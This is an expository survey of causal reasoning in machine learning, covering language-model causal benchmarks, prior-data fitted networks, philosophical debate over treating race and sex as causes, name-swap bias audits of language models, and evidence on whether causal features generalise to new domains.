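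### Tests of causal reasoning

Early tests made language models look weak at causal reasoning. According to *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), seventeen models scored near chance on Corr2Cause, a test of inferring causes from correlations. Models with extra training on the test did well, but not after the variables were renamed.

CLadder, a widely used test from 2023, consists of computer-generated yes-or-no questions. Each describes a causal graph, gives some probabilities and asks about a correlation, an intervention or a counterfactual. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that such tests measure only how well a model carries out an inference when the prompt contains everything needed. Current reasoning models often score above 90%.

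Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that these scores show causal reasoning. They generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and found patterns that reveal the answers. Comparing the first two probabilities, for example, is enough to answer many questions about the effect of an intervention. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, got 87% right after training on surface features of the text. When Clarke and colleagues removed the graph and background from the questions, five leading models' scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In one case, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

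Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned these patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. The missing-graph experiment is not decisive, because comparing two probabilities is the correct calculation when there is no confounding, and a capable reasoner can often guess the graph from the story. The models' sensitivity to a single irrelevant word is harder to explain as sound reasoning. *Caliper* (2026), which changed the wording of questions but kept their causal graphs, also found signs of memorised associations in nine open-weight models. It did not test closed models.

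*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by letting models run experiments in simulated systems whose causal structure is hidden. In one part, the model answers a specific question, such as whether one variable affects another. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of the simplest questions right in at least one set-up.

The other part is closer to an open investigation. The output of a production system has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls and recommend a fix. Chen and colleagues assign the causal roles of the controls at random, so knowledge from books doesn't help. A recommendation passes if it recovers at least 90% of the best possible improvement, and full acceptance also requires a correct causal explanation. GPT-6 Astra achieved full acceptance in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus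 5.5 in 17%. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, or more than 6% of those that needed a different treatment for one subgroup.

| Test | What the model gets | Best language models | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | Graph and probabilities | Over 90% | 87% (random forest) |
| CounterBench | Counterfactual questions with abstract variable names | 52% | 79% (same random forest) |
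| ACED, simplest questions | A question and access to experiments | 100% | 100% (active-learning algorithm) |
| ACED, working fix | A failing system and 15 experiments | 53% | 51% (test the controls most correlated with the outcome) |

Clarke and colleagues report a CounterBench score for several leading models that is far below what models of similar age achieve on ACED's questions. The gap is so large that the test format may partly explain it.

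ACED is hard to reconcile with the strict parrot conjecture. The models had never read about these systems, yet the best ones fixed about half of them, compared with 13% for random choices. They may have recalled a general method of investigation, but people who learned statistics from a textbook do that too. Some failures had little to do with causal reasoning. The GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the helpful direction in about 90% of the systems but often missed the right dose or combination. GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56% when it could reread its full experiment history instead of relying on its own notes.

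The models are unreliable when nobody has posed the causal question for them. In Zhang and Coston's coding experiment, newer models were also reliable only when given a description of how decisions affected outcomes. That description was itself a stated causal assumption, so the result counts against the idea that stated assumptions are unnecessary.

### Networks trained on simulated causes

Prior-data fitted networks apply broad training to causal estimation more directly. Do-PFN and CausalPFN, both from 2025, are examples. Their developers can't collect thousands of real datasets with known causal effects, so they simulate them:

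1. Draw a structural causal model at random from a large family.
2. Use it to generate a dataset of ordinary observations.
3. Compute the true result of an intervention in the same model.
4. Train the network to predict that result from the dataset, and repeat with many other models.

A user then gives the trained network a real dataset and gets an estimate straight away, without drawing a graph. For a dataset 𝒟, an intervention do(t) and a person with features x, the network approximates

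$$\Pr(y\mid do(t),x,\mathcal D)=\int \Pr(y\mid do(t),x,\psi)\;p(\psi\mid\mathcal D)\,d\psi$$

Here ψ is a structural causal model, and p(ψ | 𝒟) is its probability given the data and how often the simulator produces it. The simulator therefore contains the causal assumption. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) explains that existing networks differ mainly in the causal structures their simulators allow. Do-PFN draws from a broad family, including models whose effects the data can't identify. CausalFM, another 2025 network, also covers settings where special variables let an effect be estimated despite hidden confounding.

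The invented university shows what this means in practice. Suppose we ask what share of women department A would admit if someone assigned them there at random. The answer is 60% in the simple version and 36% in the version with hidden preparation. If a simulator generates only these two versions, an ideally trained network gives the following answers:

| Simulated universities with hidden preparation | Network's answer |
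|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 10% | 57.6% |
| 50% | 48% |
| All | 36% |

The records fit both versions equally well, so they don't shift the simulator's proportions, and a million more applicants would not change the answer. In the first row, the simulator never includes hidden preparation. If the real university has it, the network is wrong by 24 points, and more data would only make its answer look more precise. In the middle rows, the simulator includes both versions, but the network's answers are wrong for either university. Since admission is a yes-or-no outcome, the network's full prediction is a single percentage, and a user can't tell that it averages two incompatible explanations.

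A simulator has one advantage over a collection of web text. If its developers publish the code, critics can read it and dispute how often it generates hidden confounders. But someone who uses only the trained network may never read that code. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) criticises existing causal networks because they can't warn users when an association is confounded or when the data don't identify an effect. A network could learn to give such warnings, but only for problems that its simulator includes. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) applies such networks to sensitivity analysis, which examines how far a conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

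Simulation can also supply a person's outcomes both with and without a treatment, which no real dataset contains. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* trains a network on both. When the two outcomes share noise, that noise cancels in their difference, so the network can learn the treatment's effect from fewer people. But, as with the two test scores in Silva's example, real data can't show how strongly the outcomes are correlated, so any estimate of that correlation comes from the simulator.

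## The objection that race and sex cannot be modelled as separable causes

Every calculation about the invented university, whether it used a hand-drawn graph or a simulator, represented sex and choice of department as separate variables. Some philosophers and legal scholars deny that the two are separable. They think much of what a graph shows as an effect of race or sex is part of what race or sex is, so correcting an arrow or adding a missing confounder would not meet their objection.

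### What modularity requires

The objection is to modularity, the assumption that one can change a variable, or the mechanism behind it, without changing the mechanisms behind the others. The structural model relies on this assumption whenever an intervention replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged.

In the version of the university where each department admits women at a rate 10 points below its rate for men, we put the direct effect of sex at 10 points by imagining that women applied to departments as men do. In this imagined case, 600 of the 1,000 women move from department B to department A, and we assume that A would still admit 50% of women and B 10%.

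Now suppose A's committee marks women down because it thinks of its subject as a man's subject, and that this belief would fade if 800 women applied every year. The penalty in A would then disappear, and women's admission rate would be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%, only 2 points below the men's 52%. Modularity fails here because changing how women choose departments would also change how A's committee assesses them.

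### Sex as a social status

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) distinguishes causal relations from constitutive ones. A cause comes before its effect and exists separately from it, as a thrown rock exists separately from the window it breaks. Constitutive relations hold at a single moment and make a thing what it is. Two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom constitute water rather than cause it, and taking one hydrogen away leaves a hydroxide ion with different properties.

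Their main analogy is religion. A causal diagram could include an arrow from "Catholic" to attending Sunday mass. Modularity would then imply that if all Catholics attended a Jewish service on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would keep its present meaning and its other effects. A single Catholic can skip mass and still be Catholic, and an experimenter can easily describe such a person to an employer. But the practice helps to define the religion, so changing it for everyone would change the religion.

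The argument about sex has the same form:

1. A graph with separate variables for sex, career aims and department implies that sex would stay the same thing, with the same remaining effects, if its links to the other two disappeared.
2. The sex that matters for discrimination is a social status, which is more than a set of bodily traits.
3. Patterns such as more men than women applying to mathematics are part of that status.
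4. Changing those patterns therefore changes the status, so modularity fails.
5. Without modularity, there is no basis for dividing a gap into a direct effect of sex and an indirect effect through department.

To support the second step, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it lacks the special wrong of sex discrimination because earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes towards the humanities and away from mathematics, rejecting them would be discrimination in the full sense. So the direct effect of sex is objectionable only because of the patterns that the graph classifies as indirect effects. Knowing how a committee would treat women in a world without those patterns may not settle whether it discriminates in the actual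 world.

The third step is the weakest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that papal infallibility, another of their Catholic examples, fails to be modular *if* it is part of what Catholicism is, but they leave aside how to decide which features are part of a category. The earlobe example shows that social patterns explain why rejecting women is a serious wrong, but those patterns could be a reason to protect a trait without being part of it. A defender of causal graphs could also describe the fading belief in department A as ordinary causation over time, with this year's applications affecting next year's committee.

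The force of the objection also depends on how the 10-point figure is used. A forecast of what would happen if women applied as men do requires modularity, so the figure could easily be wrong for that purpose. It can still describe current practice, as an average of the penalties that the two departments apply now, and an auditor can compute that average without imagining that 600 women move. But the auditor can no longer assume that the other 24 points are a separate matter, which the university can excuse without asking how they relate to the 10.

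Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree with advocates of causal graphs that researchers should state their assumptions. They want "constitutive diagrams" that show which social practices make up a category, so that people can debate which treatment of it is wrong. They describe what such diagrams would do for race and sex but do not draw one.

### A different version of the same person

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, start from a sentence about one applicant: if Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission. To judge whether it is true, we have to decide what to hold fixed, change Nora's race and work out what follows. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that the second step already requires a theory of race, and they consider three:

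- On the biological theory, race is a set of inherited physical traits. We can imagine switching those, but the theory is scientifically outdated.
- On the sceptical theory, races do not exist, so there is nothing to switch.
- On the constructivist theory, race is a position in a social hierarchy, which people assign by ancestry and appearance. The concept is worth keeping in order to fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one can vary it for a single person apart from that purpose.

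That seems to leave counterfactual fairness, which compares a person with a version of themselves from another group, dependent on the outdated theory.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that a counterfactual's truth can depend on which possible worlds we count as most like ours. On a standard philosophical account, a counterfactual is true if its outcome occurs in the worlds most like ours among those where its condition holds. The claim that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust is a well-known difficulty for this account. It sounds true, yet a world in which the button fails is far more like ours than one in which the holocaust happens. Nora might keep her school and neighbourhood in one candidate world, and in another have the ones she would probably have had in a different group. The counterfactual about her could be true in one world and false in the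 other. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, replies that people share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people's models depend on their social position.

The first argument dismisses constructivism too quickly. We can coherently imagine a person not occupying their position in a hierarchy, even if it is hard to say what else would change. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about the person the same, but in the car-insurance example, the driver's preference for red cars changed along with race, and only the background factor, aggressiveness, stayed fixed.

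But they also ask how a modeller knows which of a person's features depend on race, and that question remains after the correction. They propose a list of questions for designers to answer before using counterfactuals, including which theory of race the designers adopt, whom they consulted and what they hold fixed. People who want causal graphs published could accept the whole proposal.

### Perceptions, signals and bundles

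Some researchers reply by choosing a cause that an experimenter can change. In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed treating the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause. We can then keep Nora the same and imagine changing only what the employer believes about her race.

The reply that substitutes perceived race for race leaves out everything that happened before the employer saw the application. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that earlier discrimination may have denied an applicant the chance to gain qualifications, and that the current employer's perception had nothing to do with that. So perceived race can't simply replace race in a graph that includes a path through qualifications.

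Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that perceiving race involves much more than noticing skin colour or ancestry. They cite studies in which names common among Black Americans triggered beliefs about class and criminal record.

Suppose a prosecutor reads two files, one on a Black person and one on a white person, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The shared location makes the two alike in one respect but different in another, because the prosecutor would expect to find the Black person there but not the white person. If beliefs about neighbourhood and arrest risk are part of perceiving race, a researcher who controls for them removes part of the effect under study. The researcher can defend doing so with the moral judgement that people with the same record deserve the same treatment, but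 not as a statistical correction. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to state and defend a theory of race and a theory of fair treatment. They do not say that experiments on discrimination are impossible.

Weinberger proposes that experiments change a signal of race. The experimenter replaces an applicant's name with one they would plausibly have had in another group, while the applicant's race stays the same. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but an experimenter can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The value people place on authenticity is a social convention, yet authenticity is more than the label. Similarly, race can be a social construct without consisting of the names and other signs by which people detect it.

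Weinberger concedes that the method works best when a single signal carries the information, as a name can on a résumé. Face to face, almost anything might be a signal. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, some academics commissioned a play in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, each copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male Clinton, and some wondered why he smiled so much. But people read a smile differently on a man, so these reactions do not show that viewers of the original debate were free of bias against Hillary Clinton.

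If the actor smiles less, the experimenter has to consider every other gendered gesture too. The comparison then ends up being between male and female politicians in general, rather than between Clinton and a male counterpart. Weinberger accepts that causal claims about race or sex have no clear meaning in such cases, and that signal manipulation cannot separate race from class.

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", a set of components, some of which experimenters can change. This makes each experiment easy to interpret, but it measures the effect of one component, not the effect of race as a whole. Weinberger adds that this view doesn't explain why experimenters pick the names they do. They pick names from which employers can infer race, which makes a name evidence of race rather than a component of it.

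### Keeping the group and changing the starting point

Bynum and colleagues avoid assuming modularity by using backtracking counterfactuals, which involve no interventions. They keep every equation and the person's group fixed, and look for changes in the unmeasured background conditions that would explain a different outcome.

In the simplest example, an employer makes an offer to every majority applicant and to minority applicants whose qualification score is above zero. Scores follow a standard normal distribution in both groups. The usual counterfactual question is whether a rejected minority applicant would have received an offer as a member of the majority, and the answer is always yes. The backtracking question is what would have to be different about the applicant for them to get an offer while still belonging to the minority. Their score would have to be above zero, and scores above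 zero average about 0.8. Majority applicants get an offer with any score, so the average score among those with offers is 0. The difference between the two averages reveals the employer's rule without supposing that anyone belongs to another group.

However, this approach no longer shows whether an individual would have fared better with a different race. It can also find unfairness when the decision-maker has treated everyone equally. In a simulation by Bynum and colleagues, one qualification was distributed unequally between age groups. When they counted it as part of people's opportunities, every model failed their criterion for individuals, including one that made random predictions. Random predictions treat everyone alike, so that failure reflected an inequality that arose before the decision. When they did not count the qualification as an opportunity, a simple model could pass.

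The same thing happened with the law-school survey that Kusner and colleagues used, where all four models failed once exam scores were counted as an opportunity. Someone therefore still has to judge which earlier inequalities matter, as with whether choice of department justifies a gap in admissions. The law-school model also keeps equations that link race to exam scores, so avoiding interventions on race doesn't settle what the variable "race" stands for.

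### One category in two linked models

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept that race consists partly of social facts, but still treat it as a cause. They object that Weinberger's approach works only if every troublesome feature, including university and class, is a signal of race rather than part of it. They argue that this abandons the theory of race that raised the problem.

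They introduce their alternative with a bird trained to peck at anything red. In a detailed model, the bird pecks at crimson and scarlet but not at cyan and turquoise, and in a simpler one, it pecks at red but not at blue. Nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade, so colour and shade can't both be variables in one modular model. Putting them in two linked models avoids this problem, because modularity has to hold only within each model.

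The link between the two models, called an alignment, here maps each shade to a colour. The models are causally consistent if every change to the shade has the same result as the matching change of colour. For example, changing crimson to cyan stops the pecking, and so does changing red to blue. For race, the upper model contains race and the lower one features such as ancestry, appearance, name and education. A theory of what makes up race supplies the alignment, and changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé is one way of changing race in the upper model.

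This is a good answer to the claim that a socially constructed category can't be a cause, but it doesn't justify the original admissions graph. If choice of department is part of what sex is, no causal arrow should run from sex to department in either model. An auditor can still compare men and women within a department, but only on the grounds that applicants to the same department deserve equal treatment. Mossé and colleagues allow for this. In their example, an auditor who thinks clothing is part of gender can still send a man and a woman to interviews in skirts to test how employers treat men who break the norm.

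Mossé and colleagues also leave open whether race meets the consistency condition even approximately. Colour meets it because every shade of red has the same effect on the bird. Suppose that changing the name on a résumé lowers the chance of an interview by 3 points, while changing the university from Harvard to Howard, which is historically Black, lowers it by 8. Both changes alter the race a reader would probably infer, but their effects differ, so "the effect of race" has to be some weighted combination of the two. Mossé and colleagues say the combination should reflect what makes discrimination wrong. If the effects vary too much between contexts, race may be a poor causal variable. They regard whether it is one as largely an empirical question.

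Their framework also separates two questions that are easy to confuse when we use the word "because". If a girl may not watch a violent series because she is a child, we can ask what would happen if she were an adult, or if society had different norms about childhood. The second question involves changing the alignment itself, and is close to what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want constitutive diagrams to address.

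### What a name swap changes

Tests that swap a name or pronoun in a prompt to a language model raise all of these issues. They resemble experiments on employers in design. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned names to résumés, and white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. They chose the names from birth certificates, then surveyed people to check which race each name suggested. They dropped some names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were disproportionately African-American but that respondents did not perceive that way. A survey of people can't establish what a language model associates with a name, so a test of a model needs a separate check of those associations.

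A name can also suggest class, age and national origin. Suppose a model scores otherwise identical résumés as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Names common in middle-class families | Names common in working-class families |
|---|---|---|
| Names common among white Americans | 76 | 70 |
| Names common among Black Americans | 75 | 69 |

A test that happened to compare a middle-class white name with a working-class Black one would find a gap of 7 points. Comparing names of the same class gives a racial gap of 1 point, and the other 6 come from class. If we think beliefs about class are part of perceiving race, we should let class vary, but only as much as it differs between the groups. Suppose 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants have middle-class names. The average scores are then 73.6 and 71.4, a gap of 2.2 points.

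Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, gives a general account of such choices. Let y(z, v) be the response to a person of race z with other attributes v. A race effect is any difference of the form

$$y(1,v)-y(0,v')$$

The all-else-equal effect is the 1-point gap in the table, where both groups have the same distribution of the other attributes. The within-race effect is the 2.2-point gap, where each group has its own distribution. Intermediate effects hold some attributes fixed and let others vary. The same randomised experiment can recover all of these effects.

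Leavitt reanalysed an experiment with a Spanish-language campaign to test whether Hispanic voters favour a Hispanic candidate. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect was positive. The subjects were people, but an auditor could report both effects for a language model from one set of prompts.

An auditor could narrow down how a name affects the model's output by stating the applicant's class, age and country of birth in the prompt. If the gap disappears, the name probably affected the output through the model's inferences about those facts. If it remains, race itself or some other association not stated in the prompt is responsible. Using many names of each type would keep one unusual name from skewing the result.

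It would also help to test whether the same fact has a different effect under different names, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's account of perception suggests. In the table it does not, since a middle-class name adds 6 points for both groups. None of these tests would settle whether a model's beliefs about class should count as part of its response to race.

Pronouns carry less unintended information, but whoever swaps them must still choose what else to change. In 2020, the US Supreme Court ruled on the case of a gay man whose employer had fired him for his sexual orientation. As Mossé and colleagues describe it, the majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting justices compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. A script that turns "he lives with his husband" into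 "she lives with her husband" matches the majority's comparison, while one that also changes "husband" to "wife" matches the dissenters'. Whoever writes the script may not notice that they are choosing between the two.

Most swap tests keep the rest of the prompt fixed, so they estimate an all-else-equal effect. The résumé study by Yu and colleagues is closer to the within-race design, because its résumés differed between groups in more than the name. Swapping only the names would have missed the effects that the study found through qualifications.

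## Whether causal features predict better in new settings

Advocates of causal modelling expect a model that relies on an outcome's direct causes to keep predicting well in environments absent from its training data. Anyone with data from several environments can test this by measuring prediction error, but no benchmark can settle whether choice of department is part of what sex is.

### A guarantee about the worst case

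Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the theory behind this claim before testing it. It makes three assumptions. The features include every direct cause of the outcome Y. The outcome depends on those causes in the same way everywhere. New environments differ only through interventions on the features, which may be arbitrarily large. Let 𝒬 be the set of all such environments, ℓ the loss and f_θ a predictor with parameters θ. The predictor that uses the direct causes as the outcome itself does then satisfies

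$$\theta_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_Q\big[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))\big]$$

No predictor has a lower worst-case error than the one based on the outcome's direct causes. If a predictor gives any weight to an effect of the outcome, some intervention on that effect can make the predictor's error arbitrarily large. Such interventions don't affect the error of the predictor based on direct causes, but that predictor may still do worse than others in the environment a user faces.

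In hospital 1 of the invariant causal prediction example, the error variance was 1 for the model that used exposure alone and 0.5 for the model that averaged exposure and the laboratory reading. In a new hospital whose laboratory noise has variance v, the first model's error variance stays at 1, and the second model's becomes (1 + v)/4.

| Laboratory noise in the new hospital (v) | Exposure only | Exposure and reading |
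|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 (hospital 2) | 1 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 1 | 6.5 |

The reading is worth using as long as the new laboratory's noise has less than three times the original variance, however much exposure differs between the hospitals. A rule that allows only direct causes would exclude it because it is a symptom. The practical dispute is about how often real environments fall in the lower rows of this table.

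### Ordinary training on the benchmarks

Domain generalisation is the study of models that must work in unseen environments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared ordinary training with 13 methods designed for this purpose, including IRM and group DRO. The comparison used seven image collections, among them the coloured digits and PACS, whose four environments are art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Each environment was used in turn as the unseen test, which meant training 58,000 models across the whole study.

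| Method | Average accuracy, seven collections | Coloured digits | Coloured digits, settings chosen on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 52.1% | 61.1% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 51.5% | 58.6% |

In the first two columns of figures, the researchers chose each method's settings by its accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. CORAL, which makes the statistics of a network's internal features match across environments, had the highest average accuracy, but it beat ordinary training by only 0.9 points. Under another selection rule, which held out one training environment at a time, it beat ordinary training by 1.8 points. None of the improvements was statistically significant. Replacing a small network with a larger one raised the accuracy of ordinary training by nearly 4 points, more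 than any of the special methods did.

The last two columns help explain why IRM's success on the coloured digits didn't carry over. Colour predicts the label well in most of the training environments, so choosing settings by accuracy there favours models that use colour. IRM is clearly ahead only when the researchers choose settings using data from the test environment, which a developer wouldn't normally have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Any such rule assumes something about how the new environment relates to the old ones.

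In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), IRM still scored lower than ordinary training on PACS (81.1% against 83.8%). A network that routes inputs to specialised subnetworks scored highest, at 87.3%.

These results count against particular algorithms, which might simply have failed to find the causal features. Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing the features themselves. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, where the columns of the data have meanings such as age or education. Using published research and advice from a medical practitioner, they sorted the features into overlapping groups. In the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, these included:

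- Causal: education, sex, marital status and former smoking, which almost certainly affect diabetes and which diabetes hardly affects.
- Arguably causal: all of the above plus features such as obesity and diet, where influence could run both ways.
- Anti-causal: high blood pressure and heart disease, which diabetes makes more likely.

They then trained many kinds of model on each group, about 42,000 in all, and tested them in new environments. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new environments, up to the margin of error. Their accuracy also often fell less from familiar to new environments. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments, even though models using only anti-causal features did extremely badly there in two of those tasks.

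The causal models had few features to use. In the two intensive-care tasks, only 5 of 7,491 features counted as causal, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome every time. The broader, arguably causal group is a better test of the theory because it is more likely to include all the direct causes. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models using this group lost about as much accuracy in new settings as models using every feature, so leaving out the remaining features did not make accuracy more stable.

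Methods that search for causes automatically did no better. Nastl and Hardt tried invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it returned causes in only one. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple reason why using all the features might work. If environments contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same recorded features have the same chance of the outcome everywhere, then the best predictor from all the features is the same in every environment. A model close to that predictor in one environment will therefore also do well in the others. They also point out that causal effects themselves vary between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. On their view, advocates of causal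 methods should now produce real benchmarks where those methods succeed.

### Were these the right features and the right tests?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the features classed as causal were often the unstable ones. They examined the three tasks where causal models had fallen furthest behind. In the income task, place of birth and race counted as causal, but their relation to income changed considerably between environments, while that of many non-causal features barely changed. If a direct cause keeps its relation to the outcome everywhere, either Nastl and Hardt misclassified the unstable features or some unrecorded factor confounds them.

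Nastl and Hardt anticipated that they might have put some features in the wrong group, so they trained another 468,000 models to check whether moving single features between groups, or choosing features at random, would change the result. They tried 500 random subsets per task, and none clearly beat the full set except in one education task. The better subsets in that task all left out the skill that a question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of whether a student answers correctly. The random search is good evidence for the childhood lead task, which has 7 features and so only 128 subsets, but very weak evidence for the tasks with 7,491 features.

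Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where the causal model wins. Their outcome is

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf b^{\top}\mathbf r+\text{noise}$$

where x is the causal feature, **r** stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. If s stays at 1, the model with all features predicts better. If s becomes −1, the model with x alone does. But this equation generates the outcome from **r** as well as x, so read as a causal model it makes **r** a set of causes whose effects reverse. The simulation shows the danger of relying on unstable features, whatever their causal role. The two sides agree on much of this. Nastl and Hardt think that the assumptions of the theory rarely hold in data of this kind, and Machlanski and colleagues accept that a stable symptom is worth using.

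Another reply concerns the benchmarks. On many of them, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a benchmark can't test reliance on spurious features. If those features did harm, the models that exploited them best would do well in the training environments and badly in new ones. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that detected collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Testing it at another hospital where most diagnosed patients already have tubes would not reveal the problem.

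*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) describes when a benchmark tests for this. The non-causal correlation must reverse in the new environment or become noisy enough relative to its signal. In the laboratory example, that means v above 3. Salaudeen and Chiou's team found that most leading benchmarks still show accuracy on the line, including many in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's suite. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the standard benchmarks may also be too easy for large pretrained models, possibly because similar images were in their training data.

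Average scores can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models did worse the more accurate they were on data like their training data. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some contained over half of the test set. A good average score is therefore poor evidence of how a model performs on any particular subgroup. Because the method looks for this pattern, the results don't establish how often a user would meet a similar population.

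The evidence is mixed on whether causally motivated methods reliably do better when the harmful shift is present, which weakens the benchmark objection. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added spurious correlations to clinical data and reversed them in the test environment. Domain-generalisation methods beat ordinary training significantly only when the correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than a model trained on data without the correlation. The causally motivated method in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) was only competitive on average but had the best accuracy in the worst environment, which is closer to what the theory predicts.

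### What a few labelled examples change

So far the developer has had no labelled data from the new environment, but a hospital can often label a few dozen cases before it relies on a model. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study when causal knowledge still helps in that situation in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* They consider linear regression with plentiful data from the old environment, P, and n_Q labelled examples from the new one, Q.

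Their main example predicts skin cancer from two causes, such as sun exposure, and two symptoms. The new population has a different range of skin tones, which changes how one symptom looks. The developer doesn't know whether the other symptom changes too. In a numerical version with all noise terms of variance 1,

$$Y=X_1+X_2+U_Y,\qquad X_3=Y+U_3,\qquad X_4=Y+U_4$$

In the new population, the causes X₁ and X₂ and the symptom X₃ each shift by t, while the mechanism behind X₄ stays the same. The sum X₁ + X₂ and the symptoms X₃ and X₄ are in effect three separate estimates of Y, each with error variance 1. The best model in the old population averages all three. In the new population, the shift in X₃ adds t/3 to that model's predictions.

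| Features used | Mean squared error in the new population |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The model with all four features is best for shifts below √(3/2), about 1.2, and the model with the stable symptom is best for larger shifts. The model with only the direct causes is never best, and it beats the full model only when t exceeds √6, or about 2.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. If real shifts are usually smaller than this, we should expect results like Nastl and Hardt's.

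A causal graph still helps here, by showing which features to include for stable prediction rather than just which ones are causes. If there are no hidden confounders and we know which mechanisms change, the best stable set contains every feature except the outcome's shifting effects and anything downstream of them. A model that uses only some of the causes can predict poorly in new settings. If the old data come from two environments that differ only in X₁, invariant causal prediction correctly identifies X₁ as a cause but identifies no others. A model that uses X₁ alone has an error of 2 + t², because it can't account for the shift in X₂. In this example, IRM and group DRO produce the same model as ordinary training.

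When the graph or the set of shifts is uncertain, the developer has several candidate feature sets and has to choose among them using the new examples. Let Δ be the difference in error on Q between a candidate and the best one. Kostin and colleagues prove that their procedure can match the best candidate if the differences satisfy, up to a constant,

$$\Delta\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{n_Q}$$

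This result assumes ample old data, a limited shift in the features and a best candidate that is close to the best possible linear model. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train one model on the old data for each candidate feature set.
2. Use half of the new examples to train a fresh model. Discard every candidate that differs from it by more than sampling error would explain, and keep the fresh model if none survives.
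3. Use the other half to combine the surviving candidates into one predictor. Discard those too far from the combination, and repeat until no more drop out.

The second step protects against misleading old data. Up to a constant, the result is never much worse than training on the new examples alone. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples would generally require differences of order 1/√n_Q, which is 0.1 rather than 0.01 with 100 examples.

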